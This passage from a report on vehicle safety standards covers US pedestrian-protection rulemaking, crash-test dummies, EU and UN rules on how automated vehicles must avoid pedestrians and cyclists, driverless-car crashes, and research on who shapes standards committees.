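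That August NHTSA held a public meeting on a head-protection rule. By NHTSA's account, every carmaker said the rule would require at least some major redesign. The agency dropped the rule, citing the cost, the uncertain benefits and the hope of an international agreement, which it then helped write. A country that votes for a global regulation must start its own process for adopting it but is not required to complete it. NHTSA started that process in September 2024, sixteen years after the vote.

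NHTSA announced a plan to rate new cars on pedestrian safety, but it had made no progress by 2018, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Federal Safety Officials Knew SUV Design Kills Pedestrians and Didn't Act* (2018). A 2015 NHTSA report reviewed research showing that an SUV is two to three times as likely as an ordinary car to kill a pedestrian it hits. NHTSA's 2024 proposal for a vehicle requirement to reduce pedestrian deaths was also delayed at the White House, which had received it the previous November, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Proposes New Vehicle Requirement to Reduce Pedestrian Deaths* (2024).

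The proposal adopts GTR 9's head test but not its leg test. NHTSA estimated that it would save 67.4 lives a year, after allowing for automatic braking, at a cost of about $3 to $4 per vehicle. Its yearly benefits would be $530 million to $654 million, roughly eleven times the cost.

The proposed pedestrian rule appears to have stalled. The law firm Sidley reports in *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) that most work unrelated to driverless cars or fuel economy has become a lower priority. It also describes a presidential order that requires agencies to identify ten regulations to repeal for each new one they propose. Sidley does not mention the pedestrian rule among the major rules under way.

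Ratings have moved faster. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that by September 2026, 102 models from ten manufacturers had passed new tests of the bonnet, its front edge and the bumper. The results appear on each car's ratings page, but a car that fails can still be sold.

### Lock-in, lobbying or cost

A form of lock-in best explains the case of the female dummy. A dummy is useful only with injury limits, spare parts and trained laboratories, and each takes years of tests to establish. Once regulators had all three for the Hybrid III, any replacement needed the same before they would accept it. NHTSA's 2025 rule, which revised the small female Hybrid III's chest jacket and spine box, came almost eleven years after twelve carmakers wrote to the agency about the dummy.

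Neglect of women cannot fully explain this slow pace, because the new male dummy has been delayed too. NHTSA proposed adding the mid-sized male THOR to its regulations in 2023 and was still considering the comments in 2026. Neglect better explains why engineers designed for men first and then adapted the result for women, so the female dummy entered the same slow process later.

Air bags are the strongest evidence that earlier inclusion would have changed the outcome. Carmakers had warned that a bag able to stop an unbelted man could injure children and small adults. If the original test had included a small female dummy, cars with such bags would have failed it. The case also meets Liebowitz and Margolis's strict test of a remediable error, which requires that somebody knew of a better option. Once deaths had made the problem public, it was fixed within a few years, which suggests that no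 technical obstacle had prevented an earlier fix.

Lock-in explains much less about pedestrians. The test equipment has existed for decades, and European and Japanese rules have forced carmakers to change many designs. NHTSA notes that most cars sold in America on international platforms already have the head protection. The main gap is in pickups and large SUVs, which made up about 22 per cent of sales in 2020 and are built mainly for the American market, but two pickups from the mid-2000s met the head-protection limits in NHTSA's tests.

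Redesign costs were a more reasonable objection in 1991, when no car anywhere had to meet a pedestrian-protection rule. A few years' notice would have solved this problem for bonnets long ago, because changing one during a normal model update costs far less than rebuilding a car already in production. Carmakers still make this argument about other rules. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes them asking for more time to fit new seat-belt reminders and warning that some models might otherwise be delayed or cancelled. NHTSA moved the deadline to September 2028.

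Carmakers lobbied over the pedestrian rule, though the record is limited. In July 2022 their trade association wrote to NHTSA to support a reading of GTR 9 that the agency thought could shrink the area of bonnet tested, and it met officials that December. This lobbying was about details of the rule and does not show that carmakers blocked it for sixteen years.

The agency's priorities and resources probably had more effect. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), Congress ordered 22 rules from NHTSA between 2012 and 2015, and the agency had finished six by 2022, all late. A pedestrian rule that Congress had not ordered would naturally come after those. NHTSA's staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

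The law professor Gregory Shill offers a deeper reason for the neglect of pedestrians in *Regulating the Pedestrian Safety Crisis*. Buyers enjoy the comfort of a large vehicle and carmakers earn more from it, but the harm falls on the people it hits, as with pollution. The Regulatory Review's *Solving the Pedestrian Safety Crisis* (2023) summarises Shill's claim that NHTSA focuses mainly on drivers and buyers because the safety movement that led to its creation did so. Nader's movement was a case of outsiders representing the public, but by "the public" it mostly meant people in cars. Shill argues in Streetsblog USA's *Four Ways Automotive Regulators Could Save Pedestrian Lives* (2023) that the 1966 act already protected "the public", so the law itself was not the obstacle.

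The lack of a head test for bonnets can account for only a small part of the rise in American pedestrian deaths. Annual deaths rose by almost 1,800 between 2000 and 2020, and NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety* counts 7,080 in 2024, but NHTSA estimates that the test would prevent only about one in a hundred. The Regulatory Review credits regulation for a 19 per cent fall in EU pedestrian deaths between 2010 and 2018, while American deaths rose. Vehicle size, speed and street design must matter more to the American increase than the missing test, and GTR 9 does not limit any of them.

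Advocates have had more success getting information published than getting binding rules adopted. In 2021 a congressional committee complained about "gender inequities in crash testing data" and asked NHTSA to report on its progress. The agency published a research plan on women's safety in 2022 and the THOR-05F design three years later. Prototypes existed by 2018, so outside pressure probably sped up publication more than engineering. For pedestrians, Consumer Reports strongly urged NHTSA to adopt the 2024 proposal, but only the ratings have gone ahead. NHTSA's experience suggests that ratings alone don't bring a safety feature to every vehicle. When stability control and rear-view cameras were rated but not yet compulsory, only about 70 per cent of vehicles had them.

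## Pedestrians and cyclists in automated-vehicle standards

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task within stated conditions. Standards for these systems affect whether a car hits a pedestrian, while the bonnet tests for ordinary cars affect how badly the pedestrian is injured. Engineers began writing ADS standards in the 2010s, and governments adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless cars only in June 2026, so most of the choices are recent.

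### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed her. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The software was driving, with a safety operator behind the wheel.

In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). Firm braking would have stopped it in less than half that distance. But the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements,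 so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. Uber's engineers had not designed the system to consider pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings.

Two other design choices made things worse. The software recognised an imminent crash only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited another second to act because Uber had added a delay to prevent hard braking after false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving. The NTSB named the operator, who had been looking at a phone, as the immediate cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing one.

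Uber did not need pedestrians on a standards committee to know that people cross roads away from junctions, where about three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen. The Uber crash is better evidence that no standard required the company to check its assumptions about people outside the car.

### The first standards and their writers

The best-known standard for automated vehicles, J3016, deals with the people inside the car. SAE International, an engineers' association, published it in 2014 to define levels of driving automation. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives with increasing help. At Level 3, the system drives but may ask a person to take over. At Level 4, it drives and handles its own failures within stated conditions, and at Level 5, it can drive wherever a human could.

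J3016's levels of driving automation divide the work between the system and its users. Pedestrians are not users, so a higher level does not mean that a car is safer for them. Leaving them out was reasonable for a vocabulary, but lawmakers later adopted some of its terms. The European Union's definition of an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is designed to work, copies J3016 almost word for word. Under that definition, other people on the road are part of the "traffic or roadway characteristics".

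Engineers from carmakers and their suppliers did much of the work on two ISO standards that developers rely on. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor, and includes harm to people outside the car. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are inadequately designed, and Uber's software fits this description. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 that calls for a documented argument from the developer that the car is safe, including for vulnerable road users. None of the three sets a minimum level of performance in avoiding pedestrians or cyclists.

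The industry also wrote its own voluntary guidance on the subject. In 2022, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which SAE runs for carmakers and developers of self-driving systems, published a best practice on interactions with vulnerable road users.

### Five and fifteen kilometres an hour

Europe was the first to put numbers into law for fully driverless vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers shuttles that work within a set area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and cars that park themselves. Where a pedestrian or cyclist crosses in front of the vehicle on an urban or rural road, it requires the following:

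- If the system has a clear view, it must avoid a collision at any speed up to 60 km/h, provided that the pedestrian crosses at no more than 5 km/h or the cyclist at no more than 15 km/h.
- If something hides the person, the car must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h may therefore still hit someone at 30 km/h.
- If the person is moving faster than these limits and the car can no longer avoid a collision, it may try to lessen the impact instead, but only if the manufacturer can show that this is safer.

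The compulsory track tests use the same speeds. A pedestrian dummy crosses at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy at 15 km/h.

The wording for pedestrians resembles that of UN Regulation No. 157, a 2020 rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. That rule also limits the requirement to pedestrians crossing at no more than 5 km/h. Few people cross motorways on foot, so the people writing it had little reason to argue about the figure.

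The Commission consulted the public on a draft in the spring of 2022. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels campaign group, objected in its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)* (2022) that the tests mostly involved other vehicles. ETSC's joint letter with the European Cyclists' Federation and the International Federation of Pedestrians, *Values for pedestrian and cyclist velocities are set unrealistically low*, focused on the speeds set for pedestrians and cyclists.

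The three groups pointed out that 5 and 15 km/h are often quoted as average walking and cycling speeds. They argued that using an average as a maximum leaves out the half of the population who walk or ride faster. Half of all riders exceed the average only if speeds are spread evenly around it. But the quoted averages were also too low. A Dutch study found that cyclists averaged 17.3 km/h in towns and 18.3 km/h in the countryside, and riders of ordinary e-bikes 20.1 km/h in towns. In Britain, 15 per cent of cyclists rode faster than 22 km/h on the flat.

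### The difference that ten kilometres an hour makes

A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, stops in 0.5 + 13.9 ÷ 6 = 2.8 seconds if it reacts in half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s², the rate the regulation assumes for vehicles whose passengers wear seat belts. It travels 23 metres in that time, while a cyclist covers 11.7 metres at 15 km/h or 19.5 metres at 25 km/h.

A car that did not react would cover the 23 metres in about 1.7 seconds. A cyclist on course to meet it there is therefore 1.7 seconds from the car's path at the last moment when the car can still stop short. The last column of this table gives the distance:

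| Person crossing | Speed | Covered while the car stops | From the car's path at the last moment to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the EU test | 5 km/h | 3.9 m | 2.3 m |
| Slow jogger | 6.5 km/h | 5.1 m | 3.0 m |
| Cyclist in the EU test | 15 km/h | 11.7 m | 6.9 m |
| Average Dutch cyclist in town | 17.3 km/h | 13.5 m | 8.0 m |
| Average Dutch e-bike rider in town | 20.1 km/h | 15.7 m | 9.3 m |
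| Fast British cyclist on a slight descent | 25 km/h | 19.5 m | 11.5 m |
| Fast type of e-bike at top speed | 45 km/h | 35.2 m | 20.7 m |

A crude system that began to react only when a crossing cyclist came within eight metres of the car's path could pass every test in which the cyclist crosses at 15 km/h, even with the car travelling at 60 km/h. But if the cyclist crossed at 25 km/h and the car was travelling at 50 km/h, the car would still be doing about 33 km/h when it reached the cyclist's path. Real systems predict where people will be rather than waiting for them to come within a fixed distance, so most would probably do better, but passing at 15 km/h does not show whether they do.

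The limit matters much less when a cyclist riding in the same direction as the car moves into its lane. In that case, the regulation requires the car to avoid any collision that would happen more than *v* ÷ 12 + 0.25 seconds later at constant speeds, where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. With the car at 50 km/h, the threshold is 1.06 seconds for a cyclist at 15 km/h and 0.83 seconds for one at 25 km/h. The faster cyclist is easier to avoid because the car is catching up more slowly.

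The groups asked for a limit that covered 95 per cent of pedestrians, including joggers and runners. For cyclists they wanted the speed that covered 95 per cent of riders or the top speed of fast e-bikes (45 km/h in the Netherlands), whichever was higher. The cyclist request was probably too ambitious for a compulsory test. A rider at 45 km/h is more than 20 metres to the side when the car must react, and on many streets a building would block the car's view. A limit of 25 km/h would have been easier to defend. Euro NCAP, the car-rating programme whose scenarios the regulation recommends as guidance, was already testing ordinary cars with a cyclist at 20 km/h and a running adult at 8 km/h.

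### The draft and the final text

ETSC also sent the Commission point-by-point comments, which show what the draft contained. The Commission adopted the regulation on 5 August 2022, about ten weeks after ETSC published its objections.

| Request | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Drop the word "jaywalking" | Dropped, with ETSC's suggested wording in its place |
| Test the car behind a bicycle | Added |
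| Test a bicycle moving into the car's lane | Added |
| Test a right turn across a cyclist going straight on | Added, with the cyclist at 15 km/h |
| Raise the speeds of 5 and 15 km/h | Unchanged |
| Put cyclists and pedestrians in the lane-change tests | Motor vehicles only, including motorcycles |
| Test wheelchair users and e-scooters | Named in the general duties but not in the tests |
| Let regulators set the acceptable level of risk | Manufacturers still propose it |

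Others may have asked for some of the same changes, so the changes cannot be credited to these groups alone. But the replacement for "jaywalking" uses ETSC's exact words, and the three new bicycle tests closely follow its requests. The right-turn test matters most in practice, because a lorry or bus turning across a cyclist it has just passed is a well-known cause of cyclist deaths.

The Commission accepted requests that added a scenario and refused those that made an existing one harder. The regulation's preamble gives no reason for keeping the speeds. Cyclists and pedestrians belong with the groups that attended but lost the main argument. Manufacturers began making their case early. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for technology firms, commented on a draft in April 2021 and commented again that November. ETSC had probably seen an earlier version too, since it welcomed a clause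 that "was added".

### Duties beyond the tests

The strongest reply to the groups is that the tests are a minimum. The 2022 regulation also requires a system to avoid "reasonably foreseeable" collisions, and a cyclist at 25 km/h is foreseeable. It requires the car to anticipate pedestrians and cyclists hidden from view, and it forbids giving people outside the vehicle less protection than those inside. Approval authorities may test any of these duties, must vary the test conditions, and can demand extra scenarios, so they could run a test with a cyclist dummy crossing the track at 25 km/h.

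ETSC and its partners acknowledged the general duties in their letter, but did not think they were enough. An authority may run a harder test, but it doesn't have to. A manufacturer can apply to the authority of any EU country, and approval in one country generally counts in the others, so the safety of cyclists in Utrecht may depend on how demanding another country's authority is. Engineers also tend to tune a product to the test they expect, as they did with seat belts and air bags.

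The regulation's suggested general safety target is no more than one death in ten million hours of operation, based on European accident figures, though manufacturers may propose another measure. The target counts all deaths together, so a shuttle that was very safe for its passengers but somewhat more dangerous to cyclists than a human driver could still meet it. The authority could still object under the other duties.

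### The 2026 amendment

The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026 without changing either speed. In the part that contains the tests, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) alters only a diagram and a paragraph on safety management.

The amendment does add stricter rules for cars that park themselves. They may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users who cross their path, however fast those road users are moving. This is much easier at low speed, since a car at 30 km/h that brakes like the one in the example stops in 10 metres instead of 23. The amendment therefore shows that the Commission will drop the limits where carmakers can easily do without them, which is weak evidence about what it would do for a shuttle at 50 km/h.

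The parking rules still have a gap because manufacturers specify the size of the "smallest relevant object" used in several tests. This object is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. The 2022 text included a duty to pay special attention to children and prams in car parks, which would have been easier to enforce with a fixed object size, such as that of a crawling toddler.

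### American rules on automatic braking

The United States has no federal performance standard for driverless cars. The nearest equivalent is NHTSA's April 2024 rule for cars with human drivers, which gave carmakers until September 2029 to install automatic emergency braking that responds to both vehicles and pedestrians.

The pedestrian tests are in some ways tougher than Europe's tests for driverless vehicles. The car must stop without touching a dummy in daylight and in darkness, and the dummies include an adult running at 8 km/h and a child who emerges from behind parked cars. The European regulation only requires the car to slow down for the hidden pedestrian.

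NHTSA's rule has no test with a cyclist, although more than 1,100 cyclists a year die on American roads. Cycling groups asked for a cyclist test, and NHTSA replied that it needed more research before it could write a procedure. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because Euro NCAP had rated cars on cyclist tests since 2018 and the EU was making cyclist detection compulsory for new models from July 2024. NHTSA could have started from those procedures, but it would still have had to show that they suited American crashes and met American legal requirements for a test, which usually takes the agency years.

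### The UN rules of June 2026

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. It has two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals, including EU countries, Britain and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also serves countries such as the United States, where carmakers certify their own cars. As with the bonnet tests, adopting it is optional.

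Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft technical regulation sets no measurable performance levels, so it has no equivalent of 5 or 15 km/h. Sidley quotes the draft's requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid.

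Instead, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, a safety case (a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and a way to monitor vehicles after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports the Japanese co-chair's explanation that the rules rely on these more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the overall benchmark as matching or exceeding a competent human driver.

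This approach has an advantage for pedestrians and cyclists because it gives engineers no low figure to aim at, and a manufacturer that ignored fast cyclists would have a poor safety case. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should represent a broad range of other road users' real behaviour in their tests. Under another draft summarised there, they should explain what a careful driver would do, allowing for national differences. In the Netherlands, that explanation ought to include watching for e-bikes.

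The disadvantage is that outsiders have fewer specifics to challenge. ETSC could object to the 15 km/h figure because it appeared in a public draft. A safety case goes to the approval authority, so a cyclists' federation may never see what speeds the manufacturer assumed. The guidance also creates no new obligations. Some governments may restore specific figures in their own rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's representative described a national regulation based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions of its own.

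### Who was in the room

When the UN's working party on automated vehicles sent the drafts forward in January 2026, the speakers in its report came from eleven governments, the European Commission and OICA, the international association of carmakers. The official record for May mentions statements about "deliberate efforts to ensure inclusiveness, geographical balance and shared ownership". Governments can fairly say that they represented their pedestrians, since most pedestrians vote.

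Safety campaigners also took part. In 2026 ETSC, with Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, proposed several changes, mostly to how a system hands control back to the person in the driving seat, covering warnings, where that person is looking and when other activities must stop. The proposals were relevant to people outside the car, since a bad handover can kill a pedestrian, but they did not address how the system itself should treat those people. No pedestrian or cyclist organisation appears as an author on the 2026 working papers, although a list of papers does not record who attended or whom ETSC consulted.

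Even a small organisation could get a proposal considered late in the process. In May 2026, a month before the vote, Sentient Futures, which campaigns for animals, proposed counting them as "other road users". According to GlobalAutoRegs, it also included children in its suggested definition, arguing that neither group can be expected to follow traffic rules. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They pointed out that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and agreed to discuss the definition at their July meeting.

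This suggests that groups could take part if they had somebody to send, but sending somebody is harder than being admitted. From July to December 2026 the experts on automated driving arranged four- or five-day meetings in Brussels, Sydney and The Hague. OICA's members can share the cost of attending among the world's carmakers.

### What the follow-up group will reopen

GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the UN forum agreed in June to continue the work. A new working group holds its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. It decides by consensus and must propose amendments to both UN texts by January 2029.

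The agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs includes interactions with other road users, how to assess whether a system drives like a careful human, and a 2026 edition of SAE's J3016. The group will also consider exterior signals on the car, which the first version of the rules left out. A driver can wave a pedestrian across or make eye contact, but there is no agreed substitute for these signals in a driverless car.

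Japan has proposed a lamp at the front and rear of a car to show that it is driving itself. Surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany found that about 70 per cent of people supported some visible way to distinguish such cars. The lamp would not show pedestrians whether the car has detected them, so people who want that signal will have to ask for it. Blind pedestrians would need a non-visual signal.

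Staff in a control room sometimes advise a car that cannot interpret a scene. The group will also consider what should happen when this remote assistance does not arrive.

In the United States, NHTSA is rewriting its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking public comments until July 2027. The proposed chapters cover subjects including emergency workers, road works and accessible design. No chapter is named for pedestrians or cyclists, although the one on what a system must be able to do could include them.

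### The record of driverless fleets

Driverless taxis have so far hit fewer pedestrians and cyclists than one might expect from the rules. The most detailed figures come from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, whose researchers published a comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, and 82 per cent fewer that injured a cyclist, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

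Waymo compiled these figures itself, so they call for some caution. Outsiders can check the crashes, which operators must report to NHTSA, but the mileage comes from Waymo. The figures for human drivers come largely from police reports, which miss many minor injuries, and the researchers had to estimate how many. Even a fairly big error in that estimate would not eliminate a reduction as large as 92 per cent. The figures also cover only one careful operator in a few mostly sunny American cities, with far fewer bicycles than Amsterdam or Copenhagen.

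Injuries are the only useful measure of pedestrian safety over 56.7 million miles because deaths are too rare. In 2024 American drivers killed about one pedestrian for every 460 million miles they drove, so even a fleet no better than the average driver would probably have killed none in the shorter distance.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Pulling over is normally the safe response to a collision, but Cruise's engineers had not allowed for a person under the car, much as Uber's had not allowed for a person away from a crossing. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up the taxi business.

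In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. By Waymo's account, the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The car's reduction in speed was roughly the 20 km/h that the European regulation requires for a hidden pedestrian. A driver who had already slowed down for the school might have done better than either the car or Waymo's hypothetical human. NHTSA opened an investigation.

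Waymo achieved its results in a country with no pedestrian or cyclist test for driverless cars. Test speeds therefore have little effect on the best operators, who have strong commercial reasons to avoid hitting anybody, and matter most for a weaker manufacturer trying to get a product approved as cheaply as possible.

### How easily the rules could still change

The European speeds have survived one consultation and one amendment, but they are not yet locked in. Few vehicles depend on them, because since 2022 the EU has allowed no more than 1,500 registrations a year of each type of fully automated vehicle. The March 2026 amendment prepares to lift that ceiling for self-parking cars, and the Commission describes this as a start. The Commission can also change the speeds with another implementing regulation, which is much easier than passing a new law.

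Raising the test speeds will cost less if it happens before the Commission extends mass approval beyond car parks to shuttles and delivery vehicles. A manufacturer can correct software with an update, but a vehicle whose sensors cannot detect far enough to the side would need new hardware. By then, approval authorities will also have reports, test tracks and dummies set up for 15 km/h. Regulators can keep a familiar measurement for a long time once they have built a system around it, as they did with crash-test dummies.

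The UN rules are even younger. The FIA, the federation that represents motoring clubs, calls in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* for them to be updated as evidence accumulates. The working group has two years to do that, but it decides by consensus, so any government that disliked a minimum standard for cyclists could hold it up.

Some questions may be settled in practice before the committee decides them. The first safety cases that authorities accept will contain manufacturers' assumptions about how fast people cycle and where they cross, and later applicants will have good reason to copy arguments that have already worked. If manufacturers had to publish those assumptions, cyclists' and pedestrians' groups could challenge them one by one, as they challenged the 15 km/h figure in 2022.

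## What studies of standards committees show about taking part

Each case described so far happened only once, so none can show how the standard would have turned out if the missing group had taken part. Some researchers have instead compared hundreds of patents, documents or committee members at a time. Most of these researchers studied telecoms and the internet, where standards bodies publish who attended, who wrote each document and who claims patents on it.

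### Merit and involvement

According to Fiedler and colleagues, an early study by Weiss and Sirbu (1990) found that committees leaned towards technologies backed by large firms that contributed heavily to the standards body. This cast doubt on whether committees always choose the best technology. If they did, it would matter less who sat on them. But large firms can also afford more research, and the results would look much the same if their technology was better.

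Later researchers therefore wanted a measure of quality that did not come from the committee, and they chose patent citations. An American patent has to list the relevant earlier inventions, so an invention that many later patents list has probably been more useful than one that no later patent lists.

For *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations* (2008), Rysman and Simcoe collected 1,664 notices in which firms told a standards body that they might own patents relevant to a proposed standard. The notices went to the IETF, the ITU, the IEEE (an engineers' association that writes the Wi-Fi standards) and ANSI, the successor to the association that wrote ASCII. The notices named 724 American patents. Later patents cited these an average of 2.4 times a year, compared with 1.2 times for patents of the same age and field.

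The gap has two possible explanations. Committees may pick inventions that are already important, or their choice may make inventions important, because every firm that follows the standard then has to work with them. To separate the two, Rysman and Simcoe compared each patent's citations before and after the notice. Before it, the patents already attracted about twice as many citations as an average patent, which suggests that committees choose well. Afterwards, their citation rate rose by another 19 to 47 per cent.

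The second effect matters more to an absent firm because it means a committee's approval is itself valuable. The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar argument when it accused Rambus, a chip designer, of gaining market power by hiding its patents from a committee it belonged to. Rambus replied that its technology was better and would have won anyway.

Rysman and Simcoe are cautious about cause and effect because firms tend to send a notice shortly before a committee agrees, when interest in the technology may be growing anyway, and because the notice itself is publicity. They also could not tell which of the patents ended up in a finished standard.

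Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011), in *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims*, studied patents on W-CDMA, the radio technology of the 3G system UMTS. They compared 752 American patents that their owners had declared essential with 9,562 others drawn at random from the same technical fields and years. They measured a patent's merit by its citations, adjusted for age, and its owner's involvement by either the number of work items (new features under development) the owner had supported in 3GPP or its voting weight in ETSI. Each work item needed the support of at least four firms, but only 58 of the more than 300 members of 3GPP in 2000 supported any.

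The table shows how the odds that an owner had declared a patent essential changed with each measure. Each row gives the change for an increase of one standard deviation, a common way to describe how widely values are spread around their average.

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Few controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to the patent | +32% | +34% |
| Work items the owner supported | +148% | +76% |
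| Owner's voting weight in ETSI | +156% | +69% |

Bekkers and colleagues concluded that involvement had a stronger influence than merit. That difference is less certain once the model controls for the owner's size, research spending and home region. The plausible range for work items is then 38 to 125 per cent, which overlaps with the range for citations.

Owners also decide which patents to declare. An engineer who has sat through the meetings knows which ones fit the standard, so attending may lead to more declarations without changing the standard itself. Two specialist licensing firms, Qualcomm and InterDigital, owned 302 of the 752 patents, and the model treated them separately because they declared a far larger share of their patents than anyone else. Qualcomm had made no proposals to ETSI for the 3G standard but owned the most-cited patent in the sample, so an invention that valuable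 can get into a standard without its owner's help.

### Money and delay

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), a draft of an article published in 2012, Simcoe asked why the IETF became slower at finishing standards between 1993 and 2003. Companies were joining its working groups in large numbers as the internet became commercial. Simcoe measured the private-sector share of each group's participants and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

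A group with many companies might be slow for reasons other than conflict, such as a backlog of documents to edit. Simcoe accounted for this by comparing standards with another kind of IETF document, which publishes an idea without endorsing it. These documents often come from the same groups and go through the same publication process, but firms have little reason to fight over them. If one group takes 100 days longer over its standards than over its other documents, and a group whose share of company participants is ten percentage points higher takes 178 days longer, the extra 78 days probably come from conflict over the standard.

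That matches Simcoe's estimate of 7.8 days for each percentage point. Companies' share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days, or nearly eight months, for a typical standard.

In Simcoe's mathematical model, each member backs a design, and everyone has to accept the winner. Some delay is useful because the designs improve with time. Delay becomes excessive only when winning brings private profit and the winner cannot cheaply compensate the losers, for example by licensing a patent on generous terms. The losers then hold out, hoping a later round will favour their design.

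At the IETF, proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others. Simcoe suggests that these authors were less able or less willing to make concessions. They may also have had fewer paid hours to revise drafts. Either way, people without a product to sell had a harder time, even in a body that anyone may join. The study covers only the IETF and measures how long standards took, not their quality.

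### Who gets to chair

The chair of a working group judges consensus, decides which contributions to accept, and decides whether to hold a vote. Most chairs are volunteers whose employers have a stake in the result. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after officers of one of its committees used their positions to harm a competitor of one officer's employer.

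Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, asked whether people become chairs "because of who they are, or who they work for". They compiled 310,685 records of attendance at 3GPP and IETF meetings, covering 43,209 people, along with each person's technical contributions, patents and employer. Experience and expertise were the main predictors of who became a chair in both organizations.

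Working for a leading company also raised a person's chances, but the effect was statistically significant only at the IETF. This is surprising, because people attend 3GPP as representatives of its member firms, whereas the IETF lets anyone take part as an individual. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that deliberately balancing interests may protect individual merit better than open participation does. A comparison of two bodies is too small to establish this, since they differ in many other ways. Qualcomm and Intel were among the sponsors of the research centre where Baron worked.

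Experience makes a person more likely to become a chair, but gaining it takes years of meetings that somebody has to pay for, so the system is not open to all. A rich company can also hire people who already have the experience. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) reports that Huawei recruited far more people with a record in standards bodies than any other company did. In the most recent years of the data, it also sent the most people to 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE's Wi-Fi group. Large companies generally held more chairs than their attendance would predict, but Chinese participants as a whole held fewer, despite Huawei's strong presence.

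### The IETF and its end users

North America's share of the IETF's published documents has fallen. Digital Watch's *Internet standards and human rights* (2023), a machine-generated summary of a conference session, attributes the most recent figures to Colin Perkins, an academic with long experience of standards work. The share fell from three-quarters to 40 per cent in the 20 or so years to 2023, while the numbers from Europe and from Asia doubled. Perkins still considered the participation of women, Africans and South Americans inadequate.

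These figures count documents, so they leave out people who attend or comment without writing one. Nationality is also a poor guide to whose interests an author serves, since an engineer in Bangalore may work for the same company as one in California.

Most internet users will never write an IETF document. In August 2020 the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, published *The Internet is for End Users* (RFC 8890), written by the engineer Mark Nottingham. It asks the IETF to favour the people who use the internet when their interests conflict with those of other parties. It says that engineers have no special insight into what is good for users and tells them to consult people outside the IETF.

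RFC 8890 is advice, and a working group can finish a standard without consulting anyone. It also leaves engineers to judge when a conflict exists, but the problem in earlier cases was often that nobody had noticed one. Disabled users have a more dependable safeguard in the W3C's accessibility review. Researchers could test RFC 8890 by checking whether working groups now discuss effects on users more often and whether those discussions change drafts.

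### Groups without a product to sell

Governments and standards bodies have tried to bring in groups with little commercial stake. Alshadafan (2023), in *Governance and Inclusiveness of International Standard-Setting*, studied the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment and, like ISO, has national bodies as members. The study used two decades of data on how often countries voted, opposed drafts, joined committees and ran committee secretariats. During that time the IEC took several steps to open up, including an affiliate programme for developing countries.

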